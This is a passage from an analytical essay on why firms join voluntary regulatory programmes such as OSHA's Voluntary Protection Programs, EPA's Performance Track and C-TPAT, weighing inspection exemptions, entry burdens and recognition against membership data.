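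Howard-Grenville, Nash and Coglianese thought this account left too much unexplained, because firms with much the same licence still behave differently. They argued that managers partly construct the licence themselves, by deciding which outside conditions count as problems and then which solutions are acceptable. They cited a 1991 study of how the New York Port Authority responded to homeless people in its buildings. Its staff saw themselves as technical professionals ill-suited to solving social problems, which shaped their first response. Similarly, two plant managers can hear the same complaint from a neighbour, and one will just fix the fault while the other will also invite the neighbour to a meeting.

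The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. The pulp study examines why companies go beyond the law, which a mill can do without joining a programme, while the matched study examines why a plant joins a public one. The matched study's finding that outside pressures don't distinguish members from non-members is largely a result of the matching, as Coglianese and Nash expected. It doesn't rule out that much heavier pressure from neighbours would make a plant more likely to join. Quite possibly, outside pressure mostly determines how clean a plant has to be, and its managers' tastes determine whether it applies to join a programme.

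### What ten plants can show

The study's few well-chosen pairs are good evidence that plants in similar circumstances can make different choices, and that staying out need not mean a plant has something to hide. They are much weaker evidence about how common each difference is. The researchers mostly use terms like "many" and "several" and do not give results pair by pair, so a reader can't tell whether a difference appeared in all five pairs or only in three. They call their work exploratory. They could also say little about two of the five internal factors they began with, organisational culture and managers' personal commitments, because the interviews weren't suited to finding them.

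The researchers interviewed only one person at nine of the ten plants. They usually heard about the boss's support from a subordinate, and about the plant's identity from someone whose job was to look after the environment. An organisation that seems extroverted could just have one sociable manager, and if so, the plant might lose interest when that manager left.

The interviews, like the survey, have a hindsight problem. The members had joined about three years earlier, so their trust in regulators and pride in the plant may have come partly from membership. The manager who spoke of good karma was describing something that had built up over time. The researchers suggest following a few plants over a longer period, which might show whether the attitudes or the membership came first.

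The members were also not typical of plants that might have joined. At the launch, EPA officials encouraged firms already in its other voluntary programmes to consider this one, so some early members may have joined because EPA approached them. In the later survey, 52 per cent of the respondents who weren't members had never heard of Performance Track, and another 26 per cent knew only a little about it. Most of these plants had not weighed the benefits of membership against the costs.

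The usual objection to extroversion as an explanation is that it is circular. If a plant counts as extroverted because it joins things, its extroversion can't explain why it joined. Howard-Grenville, Nash and Coglianese warn that "management style" can become a name for whatever outside factors fail to explain, and their own concept runs the same risk. One of the measures they propose for future surveys is the number of partnerships with outsiders that a plant has started, which could easily include the programme whose membership it is meant to explain. Similarly, the survey found that 75 per cent of Performance Track applicants were active in some other voluntary programme, compared with 31 per cent of other plants, but this shows only that plants that join one programme tend to join others, not why they do.

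The idea does make some predictions of its own, that members will return a researcher's call sooner than non-members and ask community groups for their opinions more often, and both turned out to be true. It also implies that publicity will appeal to some competent plants but not to others, which is useful for officials to know.

But extroversion is at best half of an explanation, because it doesn't explain why some plants care more than others about what outsiders think. The plant with a tainted past had a reputation to repair, and a plant that sells to the public has consumers' opinions to consider. Once we know these reasons, extroversion may add little to a reputational motive. The non-members also cared about some outsiders, since they wanted recognition from their customers. Their managers may have had a different audience in mind, which took little interest in a certificate from EPA.

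The finding about superiors' support seems more reliable, since at Johnson & Johnson such support was enough to bring in dozens of plants at once. But neither that case nor the survey shows whether the superiors wanted recognition, regulatory relief or protection from a new law.

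## Does freedom from routine inspections draw workplaces into the US safety programme?

Performance Track members got only low priority for routine inspections, whereas OSHA takes members of its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) off the routine inspection list altogether. Some states enforce workplace safety law themselves, but every state that does so for private employers has set up a parallel programme, according to OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026). If relief from inspections attracts firms to any voluntary programme, it should attract them to these.

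### Getting in

VPP has three levels. Star is for sites that meet all the requirements. Merit is for sites that fall short but could plausibly reach Star within two years, and Demonstration is for good sites that want to test a different way of qualifying. Nearly every member is at Star level. In December 2015, Coglianese and Nash counted 2,123 Star sites, 27 Merit sites and two Demonstration sites.

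A Star applicant must pass a test based on two rates, one covering all recorded injuries and illnesses and the other only those serious enough to keep someone off work or change their duties. For each rate, the site's three-year average must be lower than the national average for its industry in at least one of the last three years. Until 2003 OSHA used only the most recent year's national average, but these averages can change sharply from year to year. In the petroleum industry the overall rate went from 2.5 in 1999 to 3.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in 2001. Under the newer rule, a petroleum site that averaged 3.6 over those years would have passed, although its average was well above the industry's rate in two of the three. Small businesses can also leave out the worst of their last four years.

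The site must also have run a safety and health management system for at least a year. Until the 2026 revision, the system had four parts: commitment from senior managers and active involvement by workers, a thorough analysis of the site's hazards, procedures for controlling them, and training. OSHA also turns away sites with open enforcement cases or a wilful violation in the past three years.

OSHA estimates that an application takes an employer about 200 hours. If the paperwork is in order, a team visits for about four days to inspect the site, interview workers and check that the system works as described. The team often includes staff from existing member sites, whom OSHA trains as "special government employees". If the team finds a deficiency, the site has up to 90 days to correct it. Members send OSHA an evaluation of their own system every year, and OSHA reviews them again every three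 to five years.

Members are exempt only from programmed inspections, which OSHA schedules in advance. The agency can still send inspectors after a complaint, a serious injury or a death.

Most sites that finish an application get into VPP. Four of OSHA's ten regional offices kept records of application outcomes, and they approved between 83 and 99 per cent of applicants. The true failure rate may be somewhat higher, since OSHA invites applicants to withdraw if they look unsuitable. Even so, VPP is small mainly because few sites apply.

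### Insufficient, burdensome and risky

OSHA noticed the lack of interest early. In 1983, a year after the launch, it commissioned a study of plant managers' views of VPP. According to Coglianese and Nash, who draw on OSHA's 1985 notice, many employers thought the incentives were insufficient and the application burdensome, and feared that taking part might lead to interference or enforcement by OSHA.

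This is direct evidence that the exemption did not persuade many managers, though "many" is vague, and VPP was too new for them to have seen how OSHA would treat VPP members. The third complaint is the most awkward for OSHA, because the exemption ought to attract managers who worry about inspectors. But these managers have to invite OSHA in before it excuses them from inspections, so those who most want the exemption may be the most afraid to apply.

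OSHA has since tried to reduce this fear. Its policy forbids any of its inspectors who take part in the four-day review to base enforcement action on the findings for at least two years. The fear seems to have persisted anyway. In Relias Media's *When you volunteer for inspections, don't fear*, June Brothers, who then chaired the association of VPP members, said fear of the agency was the main thing discouraging employers. She had an interest in saying that employers were afraid rather than that joining was not worthwhile, but her explanation fits the Performance Track survey, in which the widest gap between applicants and other plants was over government scrutiny.

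### A rough price for the exemption

The exemption's value to a site is roughly the yearly chance of a programmed inspection multiplied by what an inspection would cost. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, counts almost 96,000 federal and state inspections in 2002 for 7 million worksites, an average yearly chance of 1.4 per cent per site. But that total includes inspections that followed complaints and accidents, which members are not exempt from. If half the inspections were programmed, the yearly chance of a programmed inspection would be about 0.69 per cent.

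Apart from GAO's counts and OSHA's estimate of 200 hours for the application, every input to the table is an assumption. Staff time costs $50 an hour, and staff spend 40 hours on an inspection at the first two sites and 100 hours at the third. The penalties are illustrative, not OSHA averages. The high-hazard sites' 20 per cent yearly chance of a programmed inspection is also illustrative. Membership lasts five years before OSHA reviews the site again.

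| | Ordinary site | High-hazard site, few violations | High-hazard site, many violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a programmed inspection | 0.69% | 20% | 20% |
| Staff time per inspection | $2,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Penalties per inspection | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Value of the exemption per year | $48 | $1,400 | $5,000 |
| Value over five years | $240 | $7,000 | $25,000 |
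| Cost of applying (200 hours) | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

For an ordinary site, the exemption is worth less than 3 per cent of the cost of applying. The inspection count is more than twenty years old, but even if inspections were five times as frequent, the exemption would be worth only $1,200 over five years. The table also understates the costs, because it leaves out the four-day review, the annual evaluations and the management system.

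An ordinary site that joins will probably get more visits from OSHA. Outside the programme, it would have a 0.69 per cent chance of a programmed inspection each year, or about one every 146 years, whereas a member receives a review team on entry and again every few years. Brothers acknowledged that members invite OSHA to look at their sites more closely and more often than it otherwise would. She thought the advantage was that members have more control over how and when OSHA comes, and can expect it to presume good will. That is closer to a relational motive, wanting a more trusting relationship with the regulator, than to wanting to be left alone.

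For a high-hazard site that would otherwise be inspected every five years, the exemption is worth thousands of dollars, and a site with many violations would more than recover the cost of applying. But such a site would probably struggle to get in, since OSHA wants a good compliance record and a below-average injury rate. A site with few violations would recover the cost only if it otherwise faced programmed inspections more often than about once every three and a half years.

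Some sites probably meet both conditions, because OSHA targets whole industries as well as individual worksites. Its National Emphasis Programs direct inspectors to particular hazards or industries, such as chemical plants that handle highly dangerous substances. A safe plant in one of these industries can expect more inspections than its own record would prompt. In *Voluntary Protection Programs Review*, Smith, Griffin and colleagues (2011), six reviewers who all worked for OSHA, recommended that the agency continue to exempt VPP members from these inspections.

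The membership of VPP gives some support to the idea that the exemption matters to such plants. Chemicals was its largest industry in 2015, with 13 per cent of sites. However, since 1992 OSHA has required plants that use highly toxic or flammable chemicals to run management systems much like the one VPP demands, so they have less work to do before they apply. Chemical plants were also common in Performance Track, where the inspection relief was weaker. They may therefore join VPP because the exemption is worth more to them, because applying takes them less work, or because their industry has a reputation to protect.

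An average cost also leaves out factors that may matter a great deal to managers. In rare cases an inspection can lead to a very large penalty, and a cautious manager might pay more than the expected loss to avoid that risk. A published violation might upset customers or neighbours. Managers also act on their own estimate of the chance of an inspection, which may be far from 0.69 per cent. These factors could make the exemption more attractive than the table suggests, but at an ordinary site they would have to multiply its value about fortyfold to cover the cost of applying.

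### The same exemption, a hundred times the members

Membership grew enormously while the exemption stayed the same.

| Date | Worksites in VPP |
|---|---|
| First year (approvals) | 17 |
| October 1985 | 41 |
| 1992 | about 100 |
| 2003 | over 1,000 |
| July 2011 | 2,447 |
| December 2015 | about 2,200 |

The 2003 figure comes from GAO, the 2011 figure from Smith and colleagues, and the rest from Coglianese and Nash. All are approximate. The 2011 and 2015 totals include sites in state-run programmes, but the earlier totals may not. OSHA's 2015 list had more than 390 sites with no contact person, so some of these may have been members only on paper.

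The exemption did not change while membership rose from 17 sites to more than 2,000, so it cannot by itself explain the growth, though it may have been necessary. The most likely explanation is that OSHA worked harder to find and process members. From 1994 it could save money by using members' own staff on review teams. Between 1996 and 2003 it raised the share of its budget spent on all its voluntary programmes from about 20 to 28 per cent.

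In 2002, the head of OSHA, John Henshaw, announced that he wanted 8,000 VPP sites. Headquarters began giving regional offices targets for new members. The targets were not compulsory, but approvals rose markedly. In 2003 OSHA also relaxed the injury-rate test, so some of the later growth may have come from easier entry rather than recruitment. Even with the targets and the easier test, VPP never reached a third of Henshaw's goal.

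OSHA once withdrew a regulatory benefit. From 1982 it let VPP members ask to be considered for variances, which are permissions to depart from a particular safety standard. It dropped the offer in 1985, citing "misconceptions" about whether it was appropriate. Membership still rose, from 41 sites that year to about 70 in 1987. The rise is weak evidence that the offer had mattered little, because 24 of the sites in 1987 belonged to one company, Mobil Chemical, and a decision at its headquarters could account for much of the increase.

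Such clusters appear throughout the programme's history. In 1985, VPP had a separate level for low-hazard industries, and all three of its members belonged to Johnson & Johnson, which later enrolled its plants in Performance Track too. A large company's safety staff can reuse much of what they learned from the first application, so the 200 hours may be a fair estimate for one site and far too high for the twentieth. The clusters also mean that the number of sites exaggerates how many managers independently found the bargain attractive.

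Federal sites are the other large group in the programme. OSHA began admitting them in 1997, and by the end of 2008 almost 200 had joined, about a tenth of all member sites. Post offices and other postal facilities accounted for 157 of them. Between 2005 and 2008, seven of OSHA's own area offices also joined as part of an effort to enrol them all, so avoiding OSHA inspections was presumably not their motive.

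Coglianese and Nash point out that the 2,200 or so members in 2015 were only 0.03 per cent of the country's 8 million worksites. They see this as a sign that the programme's benefits do not cover its costs for most sites, which agrees with the calculation for an ordinary site. But using all 8 million worksites makes participation look low, because they include many small shops and offices that have no safety department and almost never see an inspector, so an exemption would be of no use to them. The share of dangerous, frequently inspected sites with good records that have joined would be more informative, but it cannot be worked out from a national count.

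Some 1,421 sites had also left the programme by August 2015, nearly all apparently by choice; OSHA had expelled 31 and asked another 13 to leave. Many left only because the site closed or the construction job ended. The rest gave up the exemption, which suggests that it was not worth much to them, or at least not worth the annual paperwork and the next review.

### What members say they get

Members seldom name the exemption as the main benefit. GAO visited nine employers in three of OSHA's voluntary programmes, including three VPP sites, and asked what they had gained. The employers reported fewer injuries, better working relationships with OSHA, higher productivity and lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees hurt at work. GAO described much of this evidence as anecdotal, and it has the same hindsight problem as the Performance Track surveys.

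Injury costs could easily outweigh the exemption. Suppose a serious injury costs an employer $30,000, which is again an assumption, and membership prevents one every twenty years. The site saves $1,500 a year, about thirty times what the exemption is worth to the ordinary site. The difficulty is that a firm can run a good safety system without telling OSHA about it. Since applicants must have had their systems for at least a year, much of any saving will have begun before they joined. (Whether members really have fewer injuries because they belong is a separate and disputed matter.)

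Joining might still help a firm keep its system going. Brothers argued that it does, because managers know that OSHA will return and that they must send it a report every year. If so, a safety manager might want OSHA to visit so that the rest of the company keeps its promises, a plausible motive that is nearly the opposite of wanting an exemption.

Other claims come from people campaigning for the programme. The Voluntary Protection Programs Participants' Association (VPPPA) told Congress in 2025 that VPP shows what labour, management and government can do when they work together. The late Senator Mike Enzi, who sponsored an earlier bill to make VPP permanent, claimed that private members had saved more than $300 million (Safety+Health, *Bipartisan legislation seeks to make VPP permanent*). That total is hard to interpret without knowing what the same sites would have spent on injuries outside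 the programme.

The association's claim about workers has some basis in the rules, since applicants must give employees an active part in the safety system and let the review team interview them. These requirements may help a manager who wants better relations with the workforce. But they could also deter firms with poor employee relations, so members' workforces may already have been cooperative before they joined.

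VPP also offers recognition. When a site joins, OSHA presents it with a flag at a public ceremony and encourages local reporters to attend. Members can put the VPP logo on their letterhead and uniforms, and their staff can train to review other applicants, which gives them some standing with OSHA. Coglianese and Nash conclude that VPP sites, like Performance Track members, stand out mostly for their willingness to open themselves to the regulator. Their evidence on VPP, unlike their evidence on Performance Track, comes only from the programme's records and rules, so this conclusion is more an informed interpretation than a finding.

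### More recognition in 2026, and perhaps a firmer exemption

OSHA's new VPP manual took effect on 16 June 2026. It replaces the old management-system requirements with seven elements: management leadership, worker participation, hazard identification, hazard control, training, system evaluation, and coordination with contractors and staffing agencies. These match OSHA's existing advice to all employers. The members' association endorsed the change, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026).

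The manual also creates two honours. Active members can earn VPP Elite after fifteen consecutive years at Star level, and former members who reached twenty-five can earn VPP Emeritus. Both have further conditions. OSHA evidently expects long-standing members, who have had the exemption for years, to value another mark of distinction.

A second scheme offers recognition without the exemption. OSHA's parent department, the US Department of Labor, launched the Safety Champions Program in March 2026. According to OSHA's *Safety Champions* (2026), a fact sheet for employers, any worksite that OSHA covers can enrol and work through three steps at its own pace, with optional help from experienced safety staff. The steps follow the same seven elements as VPP. Participants get guidance and recognition, but the law firm Reed Smith notes that taking part has no effect on enforcement.

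Safety Champions is far easier to join than VPP, so it could attract many more sites even if they value the exemption. A better test than enrolment will be what sites do after finishing the third step. By then they will have built most of the management system that VPP requires, so applying should be less work. Sites that go on to VPP must want something that Safety Champions lacks, either the exemption or the greater prestige of Star status, while sites that stop there will have shown that they didn't think either was worth a four-day review.

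The exemption depends on OSHA's discretion. The members' association complained to Congress that VPP "can be eliminated at any time, for any reason". A firm considering spending 200 hours on an application has reason to allow for that risk, particularly after EPA closed Performance Track so abruptly. A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025*, would remove much of the risk by writing the exemption from programmed inspections into law. It would also address a fear employers had in 1983 by forbidding OSHA to issue citations as a result of its review visits.

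A Republican and a Democrat introduced the bill in the House in April 2025. The committee approved it that September by 19 votes to 16 (Safety+Health, *House committee approves bill that would bolster OSHA's VPP budget*), with only Republicans in favour (Bloomberg Government, *Safety Assistance Program, Retirement Oversight Advance in House*, 2025). It sent an amended version to the full House in March 2026. At a hearing on such programmes, Representative Ilhan Omar warned that they were no substitute for actively enforced standards (Safety+Health, *Amid push to deregulate OSHA and cut budgets, lawmakers debate compliance assistance*).

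The bill would require OSHA to spend at least 5 per cent of its funds on VPP. (Safety+Health wrongly describes this as a maximum.) More money would let OSHA review more applicants, which may affect the size of the programme more than the legal guarantee does. But the money would come from OSHA's existing budget. If OSHA cut programmed inspections to fund VPP, firms outside the programme would face fewer of them, and the exemption would be worth even less.

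## Do larger regulatory rewards bring in more members?

Freedom from routine inspections is worth little to most worksites, so EPA tried to attract more members to several programmes by offering better rewards. Coglianese and Nash compared the agency's programmes and found that those with the largest rewards had the fewest members, which they call the participation paradox. They argue that an agency that offers more also demands more of firms before admitting them, and that the extra demands deter firms more than the extra rewards attract them.

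### From a letter to a hundred meetings

The paradox is easiest to see in EPA's three best-known programmes.

| Programme | Main reward | What an applicant had to do | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | A certificate | Write a short letter | Nearly 1,300 companies |
| Performance Track | Recognition and modest regulatory relief | Complete a 29-page application and pass EPA's screening | 547 facilities when it closed |
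| Project XL | A waiver of almost any rule | Negotiate an agreement, then wait for a special regulation | About 50 participants |

Intel's agreement under Project XL took 100 meetings of four to six hours each, or ten to fifteen working weeks for anyone who attended them all. Faster permits made this worthwhile for Intel, but few other companies had so much to gain. President Clinton had said that EPA would complete fifty agreements in the first year. It took five years, and by then about half the participants were public bodies such as cities and sewer authorities.

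Some of this burden came from poor administration rather than high standards. An agreement took 26 months on average, and in the study of eleven early projects that Coglianese and Nash summarise, companies blamed their costs mainly on poor coordination between EPA's offices. A better-run Project XL might have attracted more firms without lowering its standards.

The membership totals also understate how much better 33/50 did than Performance Track. Only about 10,000 companies were eligible for 33/50, and roughly 13 per cent joined. Of the 600 large polluters that EPA invited first, 328 (55 per cent) joined, though Coglianese and Nash put the share at 64 per cent. Performance Track's members amounted to less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 700,000 American facilities with environmental permits. Many of those facilities could not have met the entry criteria, but take-up was low even among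 plants that had already done most of the work needed to qualify. EPA staff routinely contacted the 5,600 or so plants with ISO 14001 certificates, yet Performance Track had fewer than one member for every ten certified plants.

EPA also wrote personally to the chief executives of companies it wanted in 33/50, which may have helped as much as the easy terms. But one sign that the terms mattered is that efforts to continue 33/50 failed when EPA tried to add eligibility criteria, according to a 1996 review that Coglianese and Nash cite.

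### Scoring 29 programmes

Three programmes are too few to establish a pattern, so Coglianese and Nash looked at all 29 partnership programmes EPA was running in 2005, by which time 33/50 and Project XL had ended. They and a research assistant separately read each programme's official documents and scored it from 1 to 3 for entry stringency and for benefits.

A programme scored 1 for stringency if applicants only had to fill in a brief form and make a general promise, 2 if they also had to show some action, such as describing a project, and 3 if EPA or an outside body screened or trained them as well. For benefits, a programme scored 2 if it offered the usual package of public recognition and technical advice, 1 if it offered less, and 3 if it offered more, typically some regulatory relief.

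| | Low benefits | Medium benefits | High benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stringency | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Medium stringency | 0 | 18 | 1 |
| High stringency | 0 | 0 | 3 |

These numbers add up to 28, not 29. The missing programme may have combined high stringency with medium benefits, since Coglianese and Nash write that "most" of the stringent programmes offered high benefits, while in the table all of them do.

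Average membership fell as stringency rose. SunWise, which teaches schoolchildren about the dangers of too much sun, was at the lenient extreme and had about 13,000 members. A school joined by filling in a form and promising to try at least one of five activities. In return, it got some teaching materials, but EPA did not list it on a website.

Sustainable Futures, at the other extreme, offered companies relief from some of the testing rules for new chemicals. A company had to send staff on a two-and-a-half-day training course, use EPA's methods to assess the risks of chemicals it was developing, and submit five to ten of these assessments. After nearly three years the programme had eight firms, according to the 2014 article. The 2008 paper says only three had qualified for the relief.

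We can learn little from these two cases about why firms join. Schools have no use for regulatory relief, and Coglianese and Nash say they would have classed SunWise as an educational programme if EPA had not treated it as a partnership. SunWise alone adds nearly 2,200 to the average membership of the six low-stringency programmes. Sustainable Futures could only appeal to firms that develop new chemicals. Some of the other programmes were for single industries, such as magnesium or aluminium, and could never have had many members, whatever their terms. The median programme gained only about 34 members a year.

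Few of the programmes offered much of a reward either. Only four scored high on benefits by EPA's standards, and one of those was Performance Track, whose paperwork savings were tiny.

Coglianese and Nash acknowledge most of these limits. They had too few programmes to adjust for the number of potential members, how hard EPA recruited, or whether new regulation was likely. They did allow for each programme's age by comparing members gained per year, and the downward trend remained, though slight. A programme's age can matter a lot. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs had only 71 federal worksites after nine years, which is how long Performance Track lasted.

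A comparison of two EPA awards for schools comes closer to an experiment. Both awards recognised improvements in indoor air and offered similar benefits, but one had stricter entry requirements. The easier award had 54 members and the harder one had 44. This is consistent with stricter requirements reducing membership, but if schools had been equally likely to end up with either award, a gap of ten or more would occur by chance over a third of the time. Because the benefits were similar, the comparison can't show how a larger reward would affect membership.

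### The same pyramid in the states

About twenty states have developed programmes like Performance Track, and eight of them have tiers, with higher tiers offering more rewards and setting stricter requirements. Comparing tiers within a programme should be fairer than comparing separate programmes, since the tiers share a regulator, a subject and a pool of local firms.

| State | Members of the easiest tier | Members of the most demanding tier |
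|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | 97 | Just over a dozen |
| Virginia | 150 | 38 |
| Wisconsin | 82 | 6 |

A programme's top tier can have fewer members than its lower tiers even if firms want the larger rewards, because the tiers are partly stages that facilities progress through. North Carolina's lowest tier is for facilities that have promised to build an environmental management system, and the state helps them do it. Some of these facilities may be working towards a higher tier, and others could not qualify for the top tier however much they wanted its rewards.

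The extra rewards for facilities in North Carolina's top tier were recognition from the head of the state's environment department and the chance to sit on two advisory groups, neither of which is a regulatory benefit. The tier's small membership may mean that few firms will do a lot of work for more recognition, but it isn't evidence of whether relief from rules would attract them.

### Why agencies ask for more when they give more

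An agency that rewards a firm is vouching for it. If the firm later has a serious spill or is found to have broken the law, the agency faces embarrassment, hearings in Congress and perhaps a smaller budget. It also knows much less about the firm than the firm's own managers do. Coglianese and Nash compare this to the principal–agent problem in economics, where one party relies on another whose interests differ and whose actions it cannot fully observe. The usual remedies are contracts, monitoring, shared decisions and the right to cancel the arrangement. In a voluntary programme, these take the form of long applications, site visits, annual reports and the power to expel members.

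Environmental groups pressed EPA to limit the regulatory benefits it gave members of Performance Track. In January 2005, ECOS (2005), the association of state environmental agencies, praised EPA's leaders for supporting such programmes. That August, EPA asked for comments on a plan to give members more benefits. A lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected to any cut in monitoring, record-keeping and reporting. The Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, urged EPA to step back from "ever more ambitious regulatory breaks". Both groups said that the entry criteria did not ensure that members performed well enough to deserve the relief. In January 2006, the Environmental Integrity Project and thirty other organisations asked EPA to delay any expansion until it could show that the benefits to society justified it.

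EPA carried out very little of the plan. In April 2006 it let members with backup containment around their hazardous waste tanks apply to inspect the tanks monthly, instead of daily or weekly as other plants had to.

This episode supports only part of the explanation. Critics attacked the rewards and complained that entry was too easy, but EPA seems to have responded by shrinking the rewards rather than tightening entry. Political pressure can evidently keep a programme unattractive through either smaller rewards or stricter entry. Coglianese and Nash also allow that an agency may sometimes work in the reverse order, deciding on strict entry first and then adding rewards to make up for it.

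I think Coglianese and Nash's account suggests that the deeper problem is how differently EPA and the plants value the same concession. EPA gives up some of its legal authority when it lets a plant store hazardous waste for longer, but the change may mean almost nothing to the plant. Some managers told Coglianese and Nash that storing more waste would only increase their risk of a spill. If an agency bases its entry demands on how much a concession hurts it politically, and the concession is worth much less to firms, most firms will sensibly decline.

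### How a reward can work while membership falls

These findings don't show that firms are indifferent to regulatory benefits. Suppose 1,000 plants differ only in how much they value recognition, with values spread evenly from $0 to $20,000. If we keep only the regulatory benefit (R), recognition (P) and paperwork (W) in the joining inequality, a plant joins when R + P > W. Where there is regulatory relief, R is $10,000 for every plant. The table shows how many plants join.

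| | Easy entry (W = $2,000) | Demanding entry (W = $25,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | 900 | 0 |
| Relief worth $10,000 | 1,000 | 250 |

Relief adds members whether entry is easy or demanding, and without it nobody would join the demanding programme. The easy programme without relief, which resembles 33/50, has 900 members, and the demanding programme with relief, which resembles Project XL, has 250. Someone who saw only those two might wrongly conclude that relief drives firms away.

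EPA rarely offered larger rewards without stricter entry requirements. None of the programmes that Coglianese and Nash scored offered high benefits with easy entry, and only one offered them with entry requirements of medium stringency.

So they overstate their evidence when they write that promising greater rewards "simply does not help". They are more careful in the 2008 paper, where they accept that an agency could in principle offer enough to attract many businesses even to a demanding programme, but argue that politics and the law prevent it. On this reading, the paradox is a convincing account of what regulators can offer, but much weaker evidence about what firms want.

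### What happened when Performance Track's rewards grew

Following a single programme over time is one way to separate the effect of rewards from that of entry requirements. Performance Track's yearly figures allow a rough version of this.

| Year | Applied | Admitted | EPA removed or did not renew | Left voluntarily | Members at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 254 | 227 | 0 | 0 | 227 |
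| 2001 | 33 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 251 |
| 2002 | 78 | 55 | 13 | 11 | 282 |
| 2003 | 94 | 62 | 15 | 18 | 311 |
| 2004 | 95 | 58 | 15 | 56 | 298 |
| 2005 | 115 | 93 | 7 | 14 | 370 |
| 2006 | 115 | 69 | 8 | 14 | 417 |
| 2007 | 201 | 152 | 7 | 24 | 538 |
| 2008 | 52 | 42 | 16 | 17 | 547 |

EPA introduced its relief on air reporting and waste storage in 2004. It received an average of 75 applications a year from 2001 to 2004, excluding the launch, and about 121 a year from 2005 to 2008. Applications rose even though the new independent audits made entry somewhat harder in 2004, which suggests that stricter entry does not always outweigh better rewards.

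The relief may not have caused the increase, however. In 2004 the head of EPA also wrote to the chief executives of eighteen large companies, urging them to get their facilities to join. Many of the later recruits were public bodies or in recreation, and a post office or holiday resort presumably gains little from being allowed to keep hazardous waste for longer. Five organisations supplied 142 of the final 547 members, so a few decisions at headquarters could sharply increase recruitment in a given year. The sharp fall in 2008 is also hard to explain if regulatory relief was steadily attracting members.

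The departures are a little easier to interpret. Membership normally lasted three years, and the largest loss came in 2004, when the first members' terms ran out and about a quarter of them chose not to reapply. They had joined when EPA was promising regulatory relief, but in three years they had received little more than recognition and low priority for inspections. Across the programme, the most common reason for leaving was that the facility had closed, been sold or been reorganised, but a significant number of departing members said the reporting was a burden or membership was not worth much to the business.

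When EPA ended a membership itself, it was usually because the facility had not submitted its annual report. (The table shows 82 such cases. Coglianese and Nash give 49 in their text, a figure from their 2006 book that is probably an earlier count.) A facility that won't complete an eleven-page form to keep its benefits can't value them very highly. In EPA's 2006 survey, even the members who stayed wanted larger benefits and less paperwork.

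### Faster borders: a programme with a more valuable reward

The best counter-example, the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), comes from outside environmental and workplace regulation. US customs set up this security programme after the attacks of September 2001. Importers, hauliers, foreign manufacturers and others promise to protect their shipments from terrorists and let customs officials check that they do. In return, customs promises fewer and quicker inspections of their cargo.

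Applicants to C-TPAT must now meet security criteria in twelve categories, from background checks on staff to cyber security, yet the programme had more than 11,000 members in 2021, according to Gina, Farrelly and colleagues (2021) in *Assessment of Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) Program*.

The likely reason is that a firm can benefit every time it sends goods across the border, whereas an ordinary worksite might wait more than a century for the routine OSHA inspection that membership would spare it. ASIS International's *Moving Cargo Securely* (2010) describes a factory in Mexico that used to stop production at 2.15 p.m. so that its goods could cross into the United States by 6 p.m. After joining C-TPAT, it could keep working until 5 p.m. The example comes from a consultant who advises firms on the programme, and it isn't typical. In a survey of members that the magazine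 cites, 39 per cent said that their border times had fallen and 44 per cent saw no change.

Members say they want the regulatory benefit. In a 2007 University of Virginia survey for US customs, which got 1,756 replies from about 6,000 companies, members rated faster and cheaper cargo release as the most important potential benefit (Diop and Hartman, 2007, *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey*). Fewer examinations ranked first in the survey behind the 2021 assessment, according to CT Strategies' *A Holistic Assessment of CBP's CTPAT Program*.

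C-TPAT's members admit so readily to wanting fewer inspections that embarrassment probably doesn't explain why Performance Track's members ranked regulatory incentives last.

Pressure from business partners also accounts for some of C-TPAT's size. Among members that were not importers, 62 per cent told the Virginia researchers that they had joined mainly because their business partners required it. The firms that gave this reason made up more than a quarter of all respondents. A haulier may be able to refuse only by giving up its largest customers. Some of this pressure may still stem from the government's reward, because importers want faster border crossings and customs expects them to check the security of the firms they deal with.

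This may also explain why membership kept growing while the benefits were in doubt. When C-TPAT had about 7,500 participants, the Joint Industry Group, a trade association, complained that the benefits were becoming "more elusive". In 2007 only 35 per cent of importers said they had seen fewer inspections, although those importers reported that inspections had fallen by about half.

Joining C-TPAT was also easier than its list of criteria suggests. Customs certifies a company based on a written security profile and visits later to check it. Importers get some benefits as soon as they are certified, and 36 per cent of those in the 2007 survey had not yet been checked. Half of all members had met most or nearly all of the criteria before they applied. In C-TPAT, too, few members reached the top, with only about 14 per cent of the importers surveyed in the tier with the most benefits.

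Improvements to physical security, such as fences, locks and cameras, cost an average of $38,471. Even so, 91.5 per cent of the members surveyed said they had never considered leaving. That survey did not cover firms that had already left or had never joined. FreightWaves' *Small firms fail to see benefits of joining C-TPAT* describes a survey of firms that had never joined, which drew just over 100 replies from about 8,000 emails. About 37 per cent of those that replied said they lacked the time or money to apply, and more than half said that nobody had ever invited them.

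Mexico's Clean Industry programme suggests that eligibility for the reward also matters. A plant hires an outside auditor to find its violations, agrees a plan with the government to correct them, and then gets two years free from inspections. The programme tended to attract larger, dirtier plants that regulators had fined before. Such plants have the most to gain from fewer inspections, but EPA and OSHA would have turned many of them away from Performance Track and the Voluntary Protection Programs. However, a plant that joins after a fine may be trying to avoid another, so it is hard to say whether the reward or the threat of another fine led it to join.

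## Do firms join to avoid enforcement or new laws?

Some plants in Mexico's Clean Industry programme may have joined to avoid another fine. Other firms may join a voluntary programme to prevent a new law. Economists have studied this second motive mostly through bargaining models, and they have looked for evidence of both motives in programmes the EPA ran in the 1990s.

### Paying a little to avoid paying a lot

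The best-known model comes from Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a firm an agreement to cut its pollution by a certain amount. If the firm accepts, it makes the cut and the regulator stops pressing for a law. If the firm refuses, the legislature may pass a law that forces a cut, or it may do nothing. The firm accepts when

C ≤ p × L

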